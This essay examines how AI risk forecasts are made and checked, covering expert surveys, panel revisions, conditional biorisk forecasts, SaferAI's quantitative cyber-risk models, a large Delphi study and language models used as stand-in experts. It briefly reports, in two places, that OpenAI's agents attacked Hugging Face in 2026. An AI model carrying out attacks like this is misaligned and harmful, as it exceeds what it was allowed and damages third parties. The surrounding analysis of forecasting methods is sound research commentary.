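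In the first survey, researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In each of the three later surveys, the 50% date was earlier than in the survey before. If the date were equally likely to move earlier or later each time, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. That chance would fall below 5% only with six changes in a row in the same direction, which would take seven surveys.

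Even seven surveys in a row wouldn't prove much, because the rule is about the average change, not how often estimates rise or fall. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance and expects news next year. The news has a 90% chance of lowering her estimate to 5% and a 10% chance of raising it to 55%. The average is still 10%, but she will usually lower her estimate.

The rule also doesn't apply to 50% dates. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI will arrive in 2040 if a new method works and in 2080 if it doesn't, and she gives the method a 40% chance of working. Her 50% date is 2080. When she learns whether the method works, that date will either stay at 2080 or move to 2040, so it can only move earlier, even though her probabilities are reasonable. An analyst testing ESPAI should compare each round's probabilities for the same year instead of the headline dates.

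A gradual reaction to one surprise could also produce dates much like those in the last three surveys. Suppose the evidence in 2023 justified moving the date from 2060 to 2035, but researchers moved their estimates only half the remaining distance each time. They would have said about 2047 in 2023 and 2041 in 2024, very close to the actual answers, and would say 2038 in the next round even without any further news. Two separate surprises, a large one and then a smaller one, would produce the same dates for 2023 and 2024. Four surveys of different people aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

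### Results that arrive late

AI Impacts published a summary of the October 2023 survey in early January 2024, less than three months later. Researchers answered the next survey in December 2024. AI Impacts was still describing the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

AI improved a lot between the survey and its publication, as the 2025 benchmark results show. If the estimated HLMI date had kept moving at the pace of the previous 14 months, it would have reached the mid-2030s by the time AI Impacts published the 2042 estimate. This is only an extrapolation, and researchers' estimates may have shifted more slowly or changed direction. But reading 2042 as the opinion of AI researchers in late 2026 assumes that they learned nothing important in almost two years.

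The delay can also make readers misunderstand why researchers are worried. Portfolio reported the results during a run of public warnings from people inside AI companies, and SMARTmania mentioned them in an article that also covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Respondents had given the estimates behind the 10% median for extinction or disempowerment more than a year before any of this. Portfolio pointed out that the worry is older than the news, so the answers can't show how researchers reacted to it.

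Some forecasters now change their minds faster than any large survey could track. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several well-known people became much more alarmed within a few weeks, largely after METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, said that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning that AI would begin to improve itself very rapidly. His "after all" implies that he had once expected this in 2027 and then given up on that date. These forecasters are a small and closely connected group, so their change of mind is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

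### The same people nine months apart

LEAP avoids two of ESPAI's problems by asking the same people each time and publishing quickly. Its panel forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 in a survey that ran from June to August 2025, and answered the same question again in April and May 2026. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. They gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate an average.

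The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and also those of the public:

| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell by half. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters, 38%, thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade. Nine months later, the largest group, 43%, thought it would most likely be a technology of the century. The superforecasters may have reacted more strongly to the same evidence, or the experts' forecasts, which the institute had published in the meantime, may have influenced them.

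A change of sample can't explain these results, because the institute compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones. About a third of the panel's original experts and superforecasters didn't answer both times, and they may have changed their minds by more or less than those who did. The rule about revisions applies to the average, though not to ESPAI's 50% dates. If panellists used their information properly, they shouldn't have been able to predict in 2025 that their average would rise.

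But this is only one revision, by people who had all watched the same nine months of AI progress. Although 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of them may have had good reasons, but others probably just gave a different answer to a vague question. After a few more repeats, the institute can see whether the average keeps rising and whether the rest followed the people who moved first.

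### Forecasts that depend on a capability

An organiser who can't keep repeating a survey could ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event assuming something else has happened. For AI risk, the organiser could ask how dangerous a particular capability would be and, separately, when it will arrive. If the capability arrives earlier than expected, the timing forecast is useless, but the danger forecast may still be usable.

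The estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk went out of date almost immediately. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if models had that capability but screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory and AI models had stronger safeguards.

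Most of the panel expected models to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030. Within months of the survey, testing by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. The panel's timing was off by years, but it had already estimated the risk with this capability at 1.5%, so no new survey was needed to get its view. If the yearly risk stayed constant for a decade, 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% would mean about 14%.

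A forecaster should ask why the models passed so early before raising her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. If she expected them to pass in 2032, she may have imagined a world in which AI was also much better at planning experiments and many more people used it. Their passing in 2025 could mean that AI is more capable than she thought or that the test is easier than she thought. If the test is easier, passing it is weaker evidence of danger, and her estimate should rise by less. A conditional forecast lasts longer if the condition describes something closer to the harm, such as whether people with no training can complete difficult laboratory work with AI's help.

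### Economists and the pace of AI

Uncertainty in economic forecasts seems to come more from what AI progress will do than from when it will happen. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The scenarios resemble LEAP's, but respondents also gave their own probability for each, which avoids confusing a probability with a share of votes.

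Economists gave, on average, a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Yet the median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical medium-term forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters.

If progress were rapid, the experts expected growth of around 4% a year, while economists on their own forecast 3.5%. The experts also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the United States had similar growth after the Second World War.

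Karger and colleagues then found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. In an invented example, Ida gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects economic growth of 3% if it happens, while Jonas gives it 20% and expects 6%. Both expect 2% otherwise, so Ida's overall forecast is 2.1% and Jonas's is 2.8%. If Ida accepted Jonas's probability but kept her own view of the effects, her forecast would rise only to 2.2%. If she kept her probability and accepted his view of the effects, it would rise to 2.4%. News of faster AI progress would therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer.

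Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *The AI expectations gap*, which compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expected this for their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar. This evidence suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

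The results don't necessarily conflict. Karger and colleagues studied disagreement among experts about growth and employment decades ahead, and found larger differences within groups than between them. Sacher and colleagues compared two groups with very different experience of AI, and looked at how two of each person's beliefs were related rather than asking everyone to forecast unemployment under one fixed scenario. Anthropic published the study and benefits if people believe its products will do most of their work, but that doesn't explain why both groups connected their own jobs with unemployment in such similar ways.

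### What a condition can't fix

Someone still has to decide which scenario came true. Karger and colleagues' scenarios combine progress in research, creative work, robotics and other areas, and they count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. If software improves rapidly while robots remain clumsy, the world in 2030 will match none of the descriptions. Respondents were told to choose the best overall fit, but two people could honestly choose different scenarios and then look up different economic forecasts.

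Most conditional forecasts can also never be scored, because at most one of the three scenarios will happen. If progress turns out to be slow, for example, nobody will learn how accurate an economist's forecast of growth under rapid progress was.

Estimates of rare harms are hard to check even when the condition they depend on is met. It would take nearly 250 years without a large human-caused epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1.

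The institute could test the earlier answers much sooner by asking its biological-risk panel for a new yearly estimate, now that models have passed the virology test. If the median expert says about 1.5%, her earlier answer was a good prediction of what she would believe once models passed. If she still says 0.3%, she may have learned something reassuring about safeguards or about the test, or she may have originally answered 1.5% because she thought a higher number was expected.

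## Turning expert judgment into estimates of harm

The biological-risk panel estimated the yearly chance of a large epidemic in a single step. Each expert had to weigh in her head how many people would want to cause one, how often they would try, how likely they were to succeed, and what AI would change. In quantitative risk modeling, experts estimate each of these factors separately, and a model calculates the overall risk from their estimates. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors this way since the 1970s, and researchers are now trying it on AI risks, mostly cyberattacks.

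### From a benchmark task to a sum of money

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, give the fullest account of the method. They divide the work into six stages.

First, the modellers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their example lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, most of which they drop as rare or implausible. This favours attacks that were common in the past. Murray and colleagues accepted that because they expected new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. The scenarios they chose all assume a human attacker, but seven months after they published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

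The second stage breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But experts asked about narrow steps may each imagine a different method, so multiplying their answers can produce an estimate for an attack that none of them had in mind.

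Third, the modellers estimate every factor for a world without AI, using past incidents and published statistics, and a specialist checks the numbers. To test this check, Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer with false ones and gave false reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test involved only one reviewer and three false numbers.

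Fourth, they choose a benchmark for each factor and rank its tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, the set of hacking competition tasks, they measure difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve each task.

The experts join at the fifth stage. The organisers pick about five tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, they ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten, and to estimate the factor for attackers who have that system. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, giving ranges in two rounds with a discussion in between. Since the question is about any system at that level, the organisers don't need a new panel for each new model. They can use the model's benchmark results to find the estimate that applies.

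The last stage combines the answers. If *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the attempts each makes in a year, *p*₁ to *p*₄ the chances of success at four steps, and *D* the damage per success, the expected yearly damage is

*N* × *A* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *D*

In an invented example, Karin and Lars agree on the figures without AI and differ a little on what AI would change:

| Factor | Without AI | Karin, with AI | Lars, with AI |
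|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Chance of success at each of the four steps | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that all four steps succeed | 6.25% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $110,000 | $130,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $6.25 million | $17.2 million | $52.7 million |

None of Lars's answers is more than about 18% above Karin's, but his total is three times hers. Karin would report that AI nearly triples the damage, and Lars that AI multiplies it by more than eight.

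The gap is this large because Lars gave higher estimates for all seven factors. If an expert's answers were each about 17% off in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and her total would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. If all seven were 17% too high, her total would be too high by a factor of 3. The larger error is the more realistic concern, because someone who overrates AI at one step will probably overrate it at others.

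The steps also depend on one another. Suppose an attack has four steps, and half of the criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each one 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The skilled groups complete all four steps 66% of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall success rate is about 33%. Multiplying the 50% average for each of the four steps would give only 6.25%. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for the chance of success at each step assuming the attacker has succeeded at the previous one. They leave out some other dependencies, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it becomes easier.

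To carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from curves fitted to that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each calculation uses only one expert's answers because mixing Karin's cautious answers with Lars's alarmed ones would make the totals bunch together in the middle and hide how much the two disagree.

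### Small panels of security experts

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how AI changes the chance that a criminal group succeeds at a single step, creating malicious software. They invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The organisers told the experts the chance was 25% without AI. The experts raised it to between 30% and 35% for the models available at the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a system that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. That system was hypothetical when the study appeared in March 2025, but the best published Cybench score reached 82% by the end of the year.

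Most of the width of that last range comes from a disagreement between two discussion groups. On the hardest task, one group's final answers were 70%, 70% and 75%, while the other's were both 38%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a system that can solve such hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that competition tasks are tidy and isolated, whereas real malicious software requires solving many connected problems at once. Both groups had the same information about what the AI system could do, but they disagreed about what benchmark results mean outside the test, so more results of the same kind would not have settled the argument.

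Only five people's answers remained for the harder tasks, partly because two participants had misread the question. The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied all six stages to nine scenarios. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. In each of two rounds, every expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. Because this was so much work, the experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company.

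The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But quantities and probabilities enter the total in the same way, so the widest disagreements have the most influence on the result.

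The organisers also checked whether experts were less certain when their answers differed from the group's. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, unless she has reason to think the others are wrong. For each expert, the organisers calculated the correlation between the width of her ranges and her distance from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts tended to give wider ranges when they were further from the average, and others hardly did so at all. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

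Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify the factor they dispute, which is hard to do when a report says only that the risk is "significant". This is a sensible use for a model at this stage. Karin and Lars would learn more from comparing their seven answers than their totals.

### 272 experts and 24 kinds of risk

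A panel can cover many more dangers if it answers fewer questions about each. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The study covered 24 areas of risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, and experts estimated the severity of harm only in areas they knew.

Each expert divided her probability among five levels of harm for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous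 capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. If organisations and governments took cost-effective measures, the average was still above 10% in five areas and at least 5% in all 24.

These probabilities are far higher than forecasts for 2030 from tournaments such as the XPT, which Saeri and colleagues put at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the definition of catastrophe is also much broader. The XPT's definition required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues' scale puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Cybercrime has already cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to an estimate that Murray and colleagues cite, so an expert who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of large financial losses over five years, with few deaths.

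The five-level scale may also have pushed the figures up. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread her probability evenly across the levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. If half the panel did this and the other half thought catastrophe impossible, the average would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies.

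Another way to examine the 18 probabilities is to ask what they imply together. If each were exactly 10% and the areas were independent, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of them would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Using the published figures for the five areas the experts rated most severe, and 10% for the other 13, raises the combined chance to 91%. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, 18 probabilities of 10% would give a combined chance of only 10%. With the published figures, it can't be lower than 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not ask for the combined probability and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

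The low end of this range, 21.5%, is possible only if a typical catastrophe counts in about ten areas at once. However the areas are linked, their probabilities add up to the expected number of areas with a catastrophe. For these 18 areas the sum is at least 2.2, which is about ten times 21.5%. Some overlap is natural, because an AI-designed weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, but ten areas is a lot. Anyone who accepts all 18 figures should think a catastrophe by 2030 more likely than not, unless they expect a typical one to count in more than four areas.

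Perhaps no member of the panel believes this, since different experts rated different areas and the sum combines their answers. People's estimates also tend to add up to more when they judge causes one at a time than when they judge the overall risk. The organisers could find out by asking every expert for the chance of a catastrophe in at least one area. If the typical answer were 15%, the separate figures would have to be too high, because a catastrophe in any area can't be less likely than a catastrophe in one particular area.

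Most of the outcomes should be known in 2030, which is unusual for estimates of catastrophe. The panel's figures imply about a 9% chance of no catastrophe in any of the 18 areas if the areas are independent, and a 78.5% chance if they overlap completely. The absence of any catastrophe would be fairly surprising in the first case, but in the second it would be little evidence of whether the panel was right.

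### What feedback does to a panel

Saeri and colleagues hoped that repeated rounds would remove disagreements that came only from misunderstood definitions. Feedback can do this. On the easiest task in the malicious-software pilot, one expert first answered 75% when everyone else answered between 25% and 35%, then changed to 30% after the discussion.

But the pilot also shows how people can converge without getting closer to the truth. These are the answers on the second-hardest task:

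| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Second group | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the experts within each group closer together, but the difference between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. A single group of all five experts might have converged on 60%, 33% or something in between, depending partly on who argued best. With so few people this is only an illustration, but organisers who convene only one group can't see what another would have concluded.

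Convergence can even look like an improvement when the group's answer hasn't changed. If *x*ᵢ is each expert's estimate, *x̄* their average and θ the truth, then for a panel of *n* people

(1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − θ)² = (*x̄* − θ)² + (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

The left side is the typical expert's squared error. The right side splits it into the error of the group's average and the spread within the group. Suppose the truth is 30% and three experts say 20%, 40% and 60%. Their average is 40%, and the typical squared error, in squared percentage points, is 367. If feedback leads all three to say 40%, the typical squared error falls to 100. The typical expert is now more accurate, but a client who uses the group's average gets the same wrong answer as before.

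To show that feedback helps the client, organisers would have to compare the accuracy of the group's average before and after discussion, using questions with known answers. Murray and colleagues cite research in which discussion under IDEA improved accuracy. Their own pilot had no questions with known answers, so nobody can tell which of its two groups the discussion helped.

### Language models in place of experts

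Good panels take a lot of experts' time. Lorenz and Fritz point out that an American risk assessment of five nuclear power plants, published in 1990, required several hundred experts to estimate hundreds of quantities over several years. For AI, even one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and security.

The cyber study therefore used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill in the other scenarios. Claude answered as five invented security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the completed risk models suggested that the AI systems of 2025 increased expected damage.

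Two panels can agree on most of their answers and still disagree greatly about the harm. In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared the language model's answers with those of the nine human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were sometimes as much as 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% lower gives a total only 9% as large (0.3 × 0.3). The human panel predicted a much larger increase in damage than the language model did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

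The language model also sometimes estimated that an AI system would have less effect when the hardest task the system could solve was more difficult. This seems illogical, since the instructions said that the system could do all the easier tasks too. The human experts' estimate of total damage rose steadily with task difficulty, but they had seen all the tasks side by side, which may have led them to raise their answers in order.

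In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the completed models suggested that AI reduced the expected damage. The language model's written reasons mentioned that current tools might slow attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall came from the shape of its ranges. For quantities, the modellers fit a curve whose average is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

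where *a* and *b* are the ends of the curve and *m* is the best guess. Suppose the damage per attack without AI has a best guess of 100, with a curve running from 50 to 1,000. The average is about 242. The language model then raises the best guess to 120 but gives a narrower curve, from 80 to 200, and the average falls to about 127. It has said that AI makes the typical attack worse, yet the expected damage has almost halved because the rare, very expensive attacks have disappeared from the calculation.

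Human experts can make the same mistake, and Murray and colleagues think their method may miss extreme losses no matter who gives the estimates. They would prefer to model the rare, very costly attacks separately.

Lorenz and Fritz ran a more thorough test, using hidden results from three benchmarks. For the two leading models, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98. Correlation alone doesn't show that estimates are at the right level, since it would be 1 even if every estimate were twice the true result. But the average errors were also small, so the panels' estimates on these benchmarks were close to the true results.

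Part of that success was easy to achieve. BountyBench, one of the three, tests AI systems on detecting, exploiting and repairing real software flaws, and scores differ a lot between the three kinds of task. Guessing the average score for each kind gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind of task, Lorenz and Fritz found that the panels' correlation on this benchmark was 0.71, well below the overall figure.

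They also repeated the test without telling the panels the names of the AI systems or the benchmarks. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, the third benchmark. A panel that can only guess near the average of the visible results would be expected to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low one raises it. Restoring the names of the AI systems produced most of the improvement, while adding only a description of the benchmark made little difference.

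Lorenz and Fritz reasonably take this as a sign that the panels respond to relevant evidence. But the panels did well largely because they knew which AI systems were stronger than others, and that knowledge is of little use for estimating the number of attackers or the damage they do.

Agreement with human experts doesn't show that a language model's estimates are accurate. In an earlier test, SaferAI's language-model panel gave answers close to those of one of two human groups, apparently the more cautious one. If the other group was right, the model reproduced a mistake. Five characters played by one model are also likely to share more errors than five people would, so agreement among them adds little evidence that they are right. In the cyber study, their answers varied less than the human experts' answers did.

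For now, language models seem most useful for preparing a human study. Lorenz and Fritz found that their language-model panels differed systematically from the human experts on one part of the ransomware study because a question was ambiguous. When they clarified it and asked again, the estimates became consistent. Organisers could use models to look for such problems before paying any experts, though they would still miss an ambiguous question that people and models misread in the same way.

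Researchers can also rerun a language-model panel whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz reran a study of sea-level rise with observations published after the human experts took part, which would normally require a new panel of experts. This is attractive for AI, where estimates go out of date quickly, but a new estimate may be no more accurate than the one it replaces.

### What official rules ask for

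According to Jackson and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all recommend that leading developers assess large-scale risks, but mostly do not specify how.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most by calling on signatories that develop the most advanced models to do both risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation. Murray and colleagues list the four kinds of large-scale risk it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Jackson and colleagues report that the code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define the term, and that researchers don't agree on which methods qualify. A developer could therefore claim to have met the standard whether it questioned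 nine experts for a month or a language model for an afternoon.

Aviation shows that a more exact rule needs data on failures. American regulators require that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They can set this limit because engineers test aircraft parts and airlines record how often the parts fail. For AI, a similar limit would rest on elicited probabilities, and a developer could move from one side of it to the other by changing the experts on the panel or the wording of the questions.

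The 272-expert study has the same difficulty. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would probably require action. They warn that small changes in how their scale defines each level could move individual areas above or below 10%. A regulator could reasonably use the study to decide which risks to investigate first, but would find it hard to defend banning a model because an area scored 11% instead of 9%.

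Murray and colleagues plan to make their models easier to check by publishing predictions before the results of uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Security companies could test other predictions against their own records. For example, one of the SaferAI models predicts a large increase in certain ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench. If AI reached that level and the attacks didn't increase, the modellers would have to reconsider their estimates. It would be hard to tell how much of any increase was due to AI, because attackers, defenders and AI systems would all have changed in the meantime. A regulator could still ask developers to publish such predictions with every estimate of harm, so that it would have some record of their accuracy when assessing later estimates.
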